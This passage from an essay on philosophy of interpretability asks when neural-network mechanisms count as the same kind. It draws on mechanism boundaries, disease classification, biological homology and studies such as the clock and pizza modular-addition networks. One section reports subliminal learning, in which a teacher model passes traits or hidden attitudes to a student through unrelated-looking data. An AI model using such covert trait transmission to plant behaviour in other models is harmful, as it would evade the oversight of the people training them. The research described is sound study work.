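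They also suspected that the trouble might come from Craver's strict notion of a mechanism, so they checked whether Khalidi's looser networks of causes avoid it. They concluded that these networks have the same difficulties, because someone still has to decide which causes to include and how finely to describe them.

### Replies from medicine

One reply is that we needn't choose a single mechanism for each kind. Craver himself took this view with Kendler and Zachar in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011). They proposed that a network of mutually reinforcing mechanisms at several levels defines a psychiatric disorder, and that such disorders are objective features of the causal structure of the mind and brain. They called these "mechanistic property clusters". According to *The autism puzzle*, they dropped Boyd's word "homeostatic" to avoid confusion over its several meanings.

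Defining a kind by a network of mechanisms helps with the HIV and syphilis cases, since a kind can then involve both an origin and a present process. Investigators no longer have to pick one mechanism, but they do have to say which mechanisms belong to the network. That boundary is harder to draw, because nearly everything in a brain affects nearly everything else.

Chloé de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, defends Boyd's account for diseases more directly. She holds that a disease is defined by the process that underlies it throughout its course, not by what first caused it. Smoking can cause both lung cancer and heart disease, but these are different diseases because one consists of uncontrolled cell division and the other of reduced blood flow. At least for medicine, this gives a clear answer to which mechanism defines a kind.

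De Canson's answer on boundaries is less complete. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the sheath around nerve fibres, so signals travel badly. One could count the mechanism as starting earlier, with whatever sets off the immune cells, or as ending later, with the bladder problems that some patients develop. De Canson points to the several theories philosophers of mechanism have of what belongs to a mechanism, but she doesn't choose among them, so she hasn't yet answered Craver.

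De Canson's treatment of levels is the most useful part of her account for networks. Some patients with multiple sclerosis have relapses followed by partial recovery, because their bodies repair some of the damaged sheath. In others, this repair never happens and symptoms do not ease. De Canson says there is no fact, independent of anyone's purposes, about whether these are two diseases or two forms of one. Doctors treat them as one in some contexts and two in others, and she thinks a theory of disease should allow this. But it must rule out a category containing only multiple sclerosis and heart disease, because no mechanism underlies just those two. On her account, people choose groupings to suit their purposes, but only from a limited set that exists in nature.

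### Testing what belongs to a mechanism

Craver has also proposed a test for the boundary of a mechanism, called mutual manipulability. The philosopher Marie Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, explains it and its rivals. Take the contraction of a muscle fibre, during which a store inside the fibre releases calcium ions. The release of calcium belongs to the mechanism if it meets these conditions:

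- The calcium store is part of the fibre.
- Some intervention on the release of calcium changes the contraction.
- Some intervention on the contraction changes the release of calcium.

The last condition is meant to exclude background conditions. A rat whose heart has stopped can't remember the way through a maze, but getting a rat to remember the maze has little effect on its heartbeat. The heart is therefore not part of the mechanism for remembering mazes, though remembering depends on it.

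Kaiser regards the obvious alternatives as worse. Natural edges such as cell membranes don't mark where mechanisms end, because the mechanism for muscle contraction includes chemical signals from outside the fibre. Grouping the parts that interact most strongly requires researchers to choose how strong an interaction must be to count.

Mutual manipulability has problems too. If "part of" means "located inside", the first condition excludes those same chemical signals. Critics whom Kaiser cites also object that the test fails to distinguish a thing's parts from its causes. We can't change a contraction without changing the calcium, the filaments or something else the contraction consists of, so it is unclear what an intervention on the contraction alone would be.

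Even a perfect test needs someone to specify the phenomenon. Kaiser describes how a realist can accept this. On this view, scientists' interests may influence which phenomenon they study, but once they have described it precisely enough, those interests don't affect the boundary of its mechanism. Others, such as William Bechtel, think that scientists impose the boundaries. It is hard to tell who is right by studying organisms, because biologists can make only a few of the interventions the test requires.

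### Which decisions the wiring settles

In a trained network, researchers can make as many of these interventions as their resources allow. Neither Craver nor Kaiser discusses this case, but it lets us distinguish the role of convention in deciding when two mechanisms are the same from gaps in our knowledge of brains.

Suppose researchers want to find which of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads belong to the mechanism that completes the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle. They replace each head's output in turn with its average over many sentences and measure how far the score for "Mary" falls. In an invented example, replacing any one of 9 heads lowers the score by more than a tenth, any one of 26 by more than a hundredth, and any one of 131 by a measurable amount. The realist was right that these effects are fixed once the phenomenon is. But they don't determine a cut-off for which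 heads belong to the mechanism, and they would change if the researchers replaced each output with zero instead of its average.

The downward half of the test is weaker in networks than in rats. To intervene on the behaviour, researchers change the prompt, for example to a sentence in which no name repeats. That alters the activity of almost every head, including those unrelated to names, so this half of the test excludes very little. Removing heads one at a time also misses cases in which another head compensates for the one removed. Researchers know the wiring, so they can work out exactly what removing any set of heads does, but there are about 2¹⁴⁴ such sets.

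Full knowledge of the wiring settles much of the boundary question, but researchers still have to choose a cut-off and a comparison. If there were a wide gap between the heads that matter and the rest, nearly any reasonable cut-off would give the same set. Researchers can check whether there is such a gap.

The wiring is less help in deciding which mechanism should define a kind. Weights don't record how training produced them. Given two networks with similar wiring, one trained on books and one on computer code, researchers could not detect the difference in training from the wiring of one head. With the training records they could describe both the history and the present workings, but they would still have to decide which to classify by. Both of Craver's medical patterns could occur here. Different training could lead to the same wiring, and the same training procedure could lead to different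 wiring when started from different seeds. De Canson's rule would favour the wiring, which is sensible for anyone who wants to predict what a finished network will do.

Full knowledge of the networks helps least in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type. Two networks trained from different seeds almost never have the same weights, so a standard that required identical weights would make every mechanism its own type. Researchers must ignore some differences, but they can't determine which ones from a complete list. Modular addition is the best test case because several groups have analyzed the same small networks and disagreed about whether they contain one algorithm or two.

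### Adding on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, where we subtract 12 whenever the total goes past 12. Researchers train small networks to add modulo a larger number, often a prime p such as 59 or 113, by showing them pairs of numbers with their sums modulo p. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on only 30% of the possible pairs eventually got all the others right. It can't have memorised those answers, so it must have learned some procedure.

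Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that procedure in 2023. The network places each number t on a circle at the angle w × t, where w = 360° × k/p and k is a whole number. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

Q = cos(w(a + b − c)),

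which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

With a large modulus, one circle can't clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. If p is 59 and k is 1, the number just after the right answer scores 0.994, almost as high as the right answer. On a circle with k = 17, where neighbouring numbers are far apart, the same wrong answer scores −0.24. The network adds the scores from several circles, and the right answer gets the highest total because only it scores well on all of them.

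### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and reported that some networks use another one. The second procedure starts from the same circles, but the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies halfway between the points, inside the circle.

On the ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The point halfway between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195°, very near the rim. These are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same straight line through it. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has a line of its own. To add, the network only has to work out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in, hence the pizza. Its score is

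Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The new factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so a pizza network would favour the correct answer much more strongly for the first sum. The method fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Other circles again make up for this, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

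The two procedures also need different operations. The clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do. The pizza only has to take an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can do.

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention was fixed to weight the inputs a and b equally with a standard one whose attention could vary. They measured how much the right answer's score depended on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 (distance explains all of the variation) to 1 (it explains none). The fixed-attention network got 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

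"The Clock and the Pizza" also varied attention gradually from fixed to ordinary, and found sharp transitions between networks that appeared to use the pizza algorithm and networks that appeared to use the clock algorithm. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and others used non-circular shapes. On the 2023 evidence, a careful researcher would have split the networks into at least two kinds.

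### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of one procedure. Their idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number below 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, if the remainders are 1 and 3, the number must be 7, because the first remainder limits it to 1, 4, 7 or 10 and the second to 3, 7 or 11.

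A prime modulus has no smaller divisors except 1, so this exact method isn't available. McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks approximate it. Each neuron belongs to one circle and is active when the right answer is on a particular arc of that circle. The numbers are in a different order on each circle, so arcs on different circles contain different sets of numbers, and the overlap of several arcs identifies the answer.

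Three findings support this. The researchers replaced the input to each neuron in multilayer networks with a fitted sum of sine waves, and many of the networks kept 100% accuracy. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks of every design tended to use circles on which the exact method works.

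There is good evidence that these neurons respond in waves, but it is less clear how much the abstract algorithm adds. A neuron that responds in a single wave and is inactive when its input is negative will always be active on some arc, so the arcs follow from the waves. The description still excludes some networks, such as one that memorised a table or used no circles, but it was bound to fit clocks and pizzas once both were found to consist of such neurons.

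McCracken and colleagues accepted that the details differ, comparing clocks and pizzas to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. By December, many of the same researchers claimed that the details are nearly the same too, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the inputs to a whole group of neurons that share a circle. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, as expected from averaging two points. They would have formed a ring if the network had added the angles before this stage.

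They then trained hundreds of new networks and found the first-layer neurons of the fixed-attention and standard designs almost impossible to tell apart by which pairs of numbers activated them most. They also proved that the clock's ring can't occur at this stage if each neuron responds in a single wave and treats the two inputs alike in a certain statistical sense, and concluded that the ring doesn't arise naturally. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, learned a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). They still considered the torus and the disc related, because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc.

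This work comes largely from the group that proposed the unified algorithm, so it isn't an independent check. Other researchers still use the old names. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the unification but describes clock and pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, from October 2026, still says the standard network uses the clock.

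Taken together, the results support different verdicts at different levels of description:

| What we compare | Fixed attention ("pizza") | Standard attention ("clock") | Numbers side by side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the two numbers are combined before the neurons | Averaged | Weighted by attention that varies with the input | Not combined |
| Shape of the inputs to a group of neurons | Disc | Disc | Torus |
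| Effect of the distance between a and b on the right answer's score | Strong | Weak | Almost none |
| Overall procedure, according to McCracken and colleagues | Overlapping arcs | Overlapping arcs | Overlapping arcs |

Part of the disagreement was factual. The standard network either adds angles before its neurons or doesn't, and looking inside it was the right way to find out. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are correct, the 2023 description was wrong about that stage, whatever purpose we choose. Craver's problem concerns the disagreement that remains when everyone accepts each row of the table but the rows still group the networks differently.

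Each grouping supports predictions that the others don't. Someone predicting which sums a network will get wrong when only one of its circles is left needs to separate the first two networks. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network gets 33% of sums right, and its mistakes depend on the distance between a and b, while the standard network's do not. Someone predicting how many circles a network will need for a modulus of 1,000 can group all three together. This is much like de Canson's view of multiple sclerosis, in which the groupings are nested and the choice among them depends on the question.

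We can also lump mechanisms together at a more abstract level. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports earlier work in which the weights for modular multiplication contained discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that multiplies this way is an adding network with its numbers relabelled, and we could reasonably count the two as the same kind or as different kinds. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use approximate groupings of this sort for a much wider class of operations, including rearranging lists, though they tested only addition. As the shared description gets more abstract, it will eventually fit almost any network that solves such tasks, and we could then predict little from it beyond the fact that they solve them.

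### Comparing networks without finding the algorithm

The argument over modular addition took years of work on some of the smallest networks studied. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

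In practice they can't examine every implementation, so they make some. They alter components of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which gives a variant that should still use the same algorithm, whatever that is. The test then has three steps:

1. Make a variant of each of the two networks.
2. Check whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and do the same for the second. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn the activations of each into those of the other with little error.
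3. Repeat this n times, count the number of yes answers, s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks use the same algorithm, the other network should be as close as a variant, so the variant will be closer in about half the comparisons. With 50 repeats and the variant closer in 53 of 100 comparisons, Sun and Toneva's congruity score is 0.94. If the networks use different algorithms, a variant should nearly always be closer, and a count of 97 gives a score of 0.06.

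They first tested the congruity score on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average over all pairings of the four sorting algorithms, including each with itself, was 0.43, while the average between sorting and counting networks was 0.01. The score therefore distinguishes the six algorithms and also groups them into sorting and counting, much as a biologist might recognise both species and genera.

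Sun and Toneva then tested models on completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. Sun and Toneva infer that interpreting a Pythia model with 160 million weights would be enough to understand how one with 2.8 billion does the task. This would save a lot of work, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the list experiment. Models within a family share a design and much of their training, so their activations might be similar for reasons unrelated to how they find the name. A better test would compare models from different families that use the same circuit.

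Using the method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it does require knowing which components are safe to alter. For the sentences, Sun and Toneva took this information from circuits that others had already found. Someone must therefore decide where a mechanism ends before the method can test whether two mechanisms are the same, and any mistake about the boundary will affect the score.

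The choice of level remains too, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. They use the word "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" because an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and they found that a definition without such a level gave absurd results. At one extreme, we can describe a network as a single step from input to output, and then all networks with the same answers count as equivalent. At the other, we can describe every weight, and then a network is equivalent only to itself. One of their theorems gives a limit on how different two interpretations can be:

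difference ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + (difference between the activations) + (error terms).

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can vary. A very abstract interpretation allows a lot of variation, so its κ is large, and similar activations are then weak evidence that the interpretations are the same.

Their experiments don't include modular addition. If someone ran the test on the networks in the table, it would probably classify the one that receives its numbers side by side as different from the other two. The test requires a linear transformation that works in both directions. A linear transformation can flatten a torus into a disc, but none can turn the disc back into the torus, because flattening loses information. McCracken and colleagues would still count all three networks as using one algorithm.

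## Homology: sameness through common descent

Biologists often call two organs the same if they descend from a single organ in a common ancestor, regardless of how the organs work. This criterion avoids part of Craver's difficulty, because descent doesn't depend on how much detail an investigator puts into a description. It also suits neural networks in one respect, because developers often make a new model by copying an old one and training the copy further.

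### Arms and wings

A human arm and a bat's wing look different and do different jobs, but both have one bone nearest the body, then two bones side by side, then the bones of the wrist and fingers. People and bats inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, so the arm and the wing are homologous. An insect's wing does the same job as a bat's wing but has no bones, and insects evolved flight independently, so the two wings are only analogous.

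The anatomist Richard Owen drew this distinction in 1843. He defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function" (quoted in Suzuki and Tanaka, 2017, *A Phenomenological and Dynamic View of Homology*). Owen thought homologous organs shared an essential nature. Darwin and his followers kept the distinction but explained homology by common ancestry.

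Two organs can be homologous under one description and analogous under another. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, because both animals inherited forelimbs from an early vertebrate. They are analogous as wings, because birds and bats evolved flight separately. Biologists call a part or trait of an organism a character, and distinguish its identity (being a forelimb) from its state (the shape it has in one species). An arm, a bat's wing and a bird's wing have the same identity but different states.

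Owen also recognised homology within one body. A leg has the same pattern as an arm, with one bone, then two, then many. Biologists call this serial homology, and it has long been controversial. The zoologist Ray Lankester objected in the nineteenth century that arms and legs do not descend from a single ancestral limb, so common ancestry does not explain their resemblance. Developmental biologists have mostly kept the idea because it helps them explain why one body contains several versions of the same structure.

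### Descent as an essence

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 1999 that descent can serve as an essence because it determines which things belong to a kind, as in the example of the cat-like animal from a distant planet, and explains why they are alike. Offspring resemble their parents by default, so a trait persists until something such as natural selection changes it. Griffiths compared this to inertia, by which a moving object keeps its speed unless a force acts on it. We can expect the next bat we examine to have one bone and then two in its forelimb because its ancestors did and we know of nothing that would have changed the pattern.

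This partly answers the objection that huskies and border collies share ancestors but differ greatly. Breeders selected huskies for pulling sledges and border collies for herding sheep, so the breeds should differ most in the traits that matter for those jobs. But this prediction relies on the history of dog breeding. Someone who knew only that the two breeds had a common ancestor couldn't say which traits they still shared.

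### What carries an organ's identity

Griffiths's account leaves open what has to persist for an organ to remain the same organ. It need not be a particular set of genes, because homologous organs in different species can develop from quite different sets of causes. In 2020, James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner proposed that a character identity mechanism persists. This is a cohesive mechanism that acts between the early signals that start an organ's development and the formation of its final shape. The signals and the shape may both change during evolution, but biologists can recognise the mechanism and trace it from species to species. Nothing else in the embryo does its job, so disturbing one of its parts tends to eliminate the whole character instead of altering it slightly.

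A 1995 experiment shows that the causes of identity can be separate from the causes of state. Biologists switched on a gene for eye development in parts of fruit flies that don't normally have eyes, such as the legs, and eyes grew there. The mouse version of the gene also worked, and it produced a fly's compound eyes rather than mouse eyes. The gene started the growth of an eye, and the fly's own development determined what sort of eye it was. A single gene isn't a full character identity mechanism, but it shows the kind of role such a mechanism is meant to play.

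An earlier proposal identified each character with its own network of genes. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* argues that this is too restrictive, because one network with the same connections might behave differently in different parts of the embryo and so produce different characters. On this view, biologists have to look at what a mechanism does over time as well as at its parts and connections.

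Biology also has an unsolved parthood question. *Developmental causation and the problem of homology* (Baum, 2013) notes that biologists agree homologous traits come from a common ancestor, but have no adequate account of what makes something one trait or what inheriting it consists in. Baum proposes a counterfactual test that links each trait to the genetic information that makes the difference to whether it develops.

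### Otsuka's definition

Jun Otsuka, a philosopher of biology, proposed a formal definition in a 2017 article in *Philosophy of Science*. He defines homology as the persistence of a developmental mechanism through common ancestry. He represents the mechanism by a causal graph, in which each node is a variable and each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Two graphs are isomorphic if we can pair their nodes one to one so that an arrow runs from u to v in the first graph exactly when an arrow runs from u's partner to v's partner in the second. Two parts are homologous if their graphs are isomorphic and this structure has persisted along the lines of descent that connect them.

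As an invented example, suppose that a chemical signal S sets a finger's growth rate G, which sets its length L, so the graph is S → G → L. In people and in the common ancestor they share with bats, G = 2S and L = 3G. In bats, G = 6S and L = 3G. When S is 1, a person's finger has length 6 and a bat's has length 18. The different numbers give the fingers different states, but the fingers count as homologous because their identity depends on the arrows, which are the same.

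In a third animal, L = 3G + S. Its finger has length 7 when S is 1, much closer to a person's, but the signal affects length directly as well as through growth. If a biologist held G fixed and increased S, the finger would get longer in this animal but not in people or bats. The graph has an extra arrow from S to L, so this mechanism is not homologous to the other two, despite the similar lengths.

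Isomorphism alone would be too easy to satisfy. When a finger presses a switch that turns on a lamp, that is also a chain of three variables. Requiring common descent excludes this case. Descent also helps when two graphs match in more than one way. If G affected both the length and the width of the finger, and nothing else distinguished these two effects, we could pair length with length or length with width, and we would need each variable's history to know which pairing was right.

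A more serious problem is that the graph depends on how finely we describe the mechanism. Suppose another biologist divides the bat's growth rate into two growth zones, with G₁ = 4S, G₂ = 2S and L = 3G₁ + 3G₂. Her graph has four nodes, so it isn't isomorphic to the human graph, although nothing about bats has changed. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (Otsuka and Saigo, 2022) gives a criterion for comparing causal models with different graphs when one graph maps onto the other with its arrows preserved. Roughly, the models are equivalent if simplifying and then calculating gives the same answer as calculating and then simplifying. Here we can replace the two zones with their sum, because length depends only on G₁ + G₂. If instead L = 3G₁ + G₂, the sum would no longer determine the length and the simplification would fail.

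Under this criterion, only some simplifications are legitimate, but someone still has to choose one. Common descent therefore solves less of Craver's problem than it seemed to. Whether two animals have a common ancestor doesn't depend on our purposes, but whether they inherited *the same mechanism* from it depends partly on how we describe mechanisms.

### Descent in networks

These accounts were not designed for neural networks, but the closest thing to descent there is the passing on of weights:

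| How the networks are related | What they share | How to match their attention heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run | The later weights are the earlier ones plus many small changes | By layer and number within the layer |
| Models fine-tuned from the same base | All their weights at the moment they split | By layer and number within the layer |
| Networks trained from different seeds | Their design, and often their training data, but no trained ancestor | There is no default match |

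By this standard, a head in a base model is homologous to the head in the same place in a fine-tuned copy, even if fine-tuning has changed its function. Two induction heads in networks trained from different seeds are at best analogous.

Part of the biological picture carries over well. Fine-tuned models form a branching tree and grow more different as training continues after a split. Griffiths's inertia is, if anything, more literal in networks, because a weight stays exactly as it was unless training changes it. Developers sometimes freeze most of a model's weights while they fine-tune the rest.

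The parallel fails in other places. A species is a population of varied organisms, whereas a model is one set of weights. Natural selection works because some variants leave more offspring than others, but training usually adjusts a single network instead of producing many variants and keeping the best. Developers do choose which finished models to build on, but they choose among a few whole models, and their reasons may include the licence or the price.

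Animals and networks also inherit structures differently. A bat embryo has to build its own wing, so biologists need an account of what carries the wing's identity from one generation to the next. A fine-tuned model receives its attention heads already formed, which makes them easier to trace but makes their persistence weaker evidence that they matter. If embryos have rebuilt a structure over millions of years, selection has had many chances to remove it, so its survival suggests that it matters. A head may survive fine-tuning only because the new training data produced little or no gradient on its weights.

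Brigandt (2001) argues in *Homology and the Origin of Correspondence* that standard accounts of homology presuppose a version of the sameness they are meant to explain. If we call two arms the same because both come from an ancestor's forelimb, we have already matched each arm with that forelimb. Copying a network's weights avoids this circularity for neurons and heads, because each keeps its place in the network and we can follow it from one checkpoint to the next without judging what it resembles. SAE latents and circuits have no such fixed place, so a researcher who finds a latent for French text in a base model and another in its fine-tuned copy still has to decide whether they correspond.

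Networks can have a form of serial homology. The Korean company Upstage built its language model SOLAR 10.7B from a model with 32 layers. It made two copies, dropped the last eight layers of one and the first eight of the other, stacked the remaining layers and continued training. The 16 middle layers of the original therefore occur twice in the new model, and each head in one set has a counterpart in the other that started with identical weights. Lankester's objection doesn't apply, because the two heads descend from one ancestor. Genes duplicate in a similar way, and when the copies have diverged far enough, biologists can no longer reconstruct their history from the sequences. The copied layers could become equally hard to recognise after enough training, but we could still tell which layers correspond from Upstage's account of how it built the model.

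### A head that changes its job

Two of the small bones in the human middle ear descend from bones that formed the jaw joint in our distant ancestors. They now transmit sound, but they are homologous to the bones that still form the jaw joint in lizards. Owen's definition allows this because it explicitly applies regardless of function.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two types of attention head in 12 language models. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, while the activations of function-vector heads encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as translation into French. When they removed heads of each type, they found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. They also found that many function-vector heads had started as induction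 heads and changed during training. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn.

If we define heads by function, an induction head disappeared and a function-vector head took its place, whereas by descent one head changed its state, as the jaw bones did. The description by descent is useful because it lets us ask what the head kept from its earlier function, a question the functional description leaves out.

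But descent alone is too weak a test of sameness here. The architecture guarantees that every head at one checkpoint has a successor at the next, so a head would count as the same even if training had replaced everything in it. An ear bone, by contrast, is still a bone and keeps much of the development and connections of the jaw bone it evolved from. Researchers would have to find some part of the old mechanism at work in the new one to show that more than the head's place in the architecture had persisted. For example, if the head still read the labels that previous-token heads write, the case would resemble the ear bones. If the old connections were gone, it would be better to say that one mechanism had replaced another in the same place.

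Biologists face the same choice when they divide organisms into characters. DiFrisco points out that characters can be parts, properties or activities, and that these ways of dividing an organism are not equivalent. Similarly, an attention head that changes from induction to encoding tasks is one unit if we count parts and two if we count activities, and neither description is a mistake.

### Trott's five axes

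Trott considers what researchers might mean when they say that two models have the same circuit. He took the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by which genes are active in them, what they do, when they are active and what they connect to. He proposes five axes along which the components of two models can correspond:

- function, if they do the same thing;
- position, if they are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth;
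- development, if they appear at a similar point in training;
- relations to other components, as when an induction head works with a previous-token head;
- configuration, if they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

He thinks function is probably the only axis necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on several of the other axes should make us more confident that the circuits are the same. Descent isn't one of the axes, and Owen's definition, by contrast, doesn't require homologous parts to share a function.

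Trott tested position and development in his study of previous-token heads, whose 36 Pythia models ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights. He gave each model ten English stories at 16 points in its training. For each head he calculated the average attention that a token paid to the one before it,

R = (A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)) / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. In a four-token sentence with attention of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, R would be 0.8.

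The timing was very consistent. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest value of R across all 36 models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their heads ended up attending more to the previous token. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are slightly weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and stay high will correlate strongly, and few of Trott's checkpoints come after step 1,000.

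The heads were less consistent in position. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and their position had little consistency across model sizes, apart from some tendency to form in the middle layers. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not. He measured only attention patterns, so the study doesn't show whether the heads do the same job in each model's predictions.

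None of the 36 models descends from any other, so their common timing must come from something else they share, such as their training data, their design and the task of predicting the next token. Biologists have often treated similar development as a sign of common ancestry, but between separately trained networks it is a sign of similar training conditions. A head's exact position is better evidence of descent. Trott notes that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 3 of a given layer to do the same job in two separately trained models. There is a reason in a model and its fine-tuned copy, because one head is a copy of the other.

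### Does descent support predictions?

Love has argued that homology can justify extending a finding to new organisms where sameness of function alone cannot. For example, human and octopus eyes both focus light through a lens onto a layer of sensitive cells, but they evolved separately. A human eye has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it. From this, one could correctly predict a blind spot in horses, which inherited the same arrangement. The prediction would fail for octopuses because, although their eyes do the same job, their nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina.

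The equivalent prediction for networks is that findings about a base model will hold at the same places in models fine-tuned from it. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a circuit that a 7-billion-weight Llama model uses to track which object is in which box. Essentially the same circuit did this in versions fine-tuned for different purposes. The original circuit's components, run alone in the fine-tuned models, performed the task better than the whole original model. Fine-tuning had improved the circuit without replacing it. This is only one circuit, however, and more extensive fine-tuning might disrupt it.

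Subliminal learning provides another test of the value of descent. Alex Cloud and colleagues coined the term in 2025 for one language model passing a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model, a second copy of the same base model, on those lists. The student chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The trait generally did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers say started from the same weights.

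Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why common weights matter. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table that gives, for the student's training inputs, how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by

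δ = η Jᵀ J Δ,

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the two changes is δ · Δ = η |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So whatever the inputs are, imitation never moves the student against the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student partly along it. For example, if there are two weights, J = (2, 1) and Δ = (0.1, 0), then JΔ is 0.2 and the student's weights change by η × (0.4, 0.2). The first weight moves the same way as the teacher's did. If the student had started from other weights, the difference between the outputs would also reflect everything else that separates the models, and the result would no longer hold.

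Models with a common base usually share their design and training data too, so the language experiments don't isolate the effect of descent very well. An experiment with small image classifiers isolates it better. Students were trained on images of random noise, only to imitate a teacher's extra outputs, which did not stand for any digit. They still learned to recognise handwritten digits fairly well, and this depended on their having the same random starting weights as the teacher. A common ancestor is therefore enough to support some predictions, even if that ancestor had learned nothing.

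Later work has narrowed the finding. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect in other models and traced it to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Andrew Draganov and colleagues reported a related method that passes hidden attitudes between unrelated models through ordinary-looking text. Shared descent seems to matter most when the data carry no relevant meaning, as with lists of numbers. Text may contain subtle cues that any model can learn from, just as people can.

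The results on subliminal learning show that two models with similar abilities can respond to the same training data very differently because of their ancestry, a difference that a classification by function would miss. These results concern all of a model's weights, so they don't show that any particular head or latent is a unit.

### Recovering a lineage

These predictions are only useful if we know how models are related. Developers often don't document which model they started from, and some have reasons to hide it. In 2024, Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues proposed a way to reconstruct the family tree from the weights. It uses the distance between models, which is small for close relatives, and the number of unusually large or small weights. That number tends to change steadily in one direction during a given stage of training, so it indicates which model came first. Suppose that models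 A and B are 2 units apart, A and C are 3 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. The shortest set of links connecting all three joins A to B and A to C. If the number of unusual weights suggests that A is the oldest, A is probably the base model of the other two.

Many companies don't publish weights, so other researchers have worked with outputs alone. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models were related by checking whether they agreed on the next token more often than unrelated models do. Across collections totaling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test identified as related were in fact related, and it identified 80–90% of all related pairs.

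Biologists infer family trees from similarities, so they risk circular reasoning when they use those trees to decide which traits are homologous. The same problem arises if researchers infer that two models are related because their heads are similar, then cite that relationship as evidence that the heads are the same. They can avoid it by leaving out the layer they are studying when they reconstruct the tree. Circularity is often easier to avoid in networks than in biology, because training records sometimes give the ancestry directly.

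### Whether homologues are kinds

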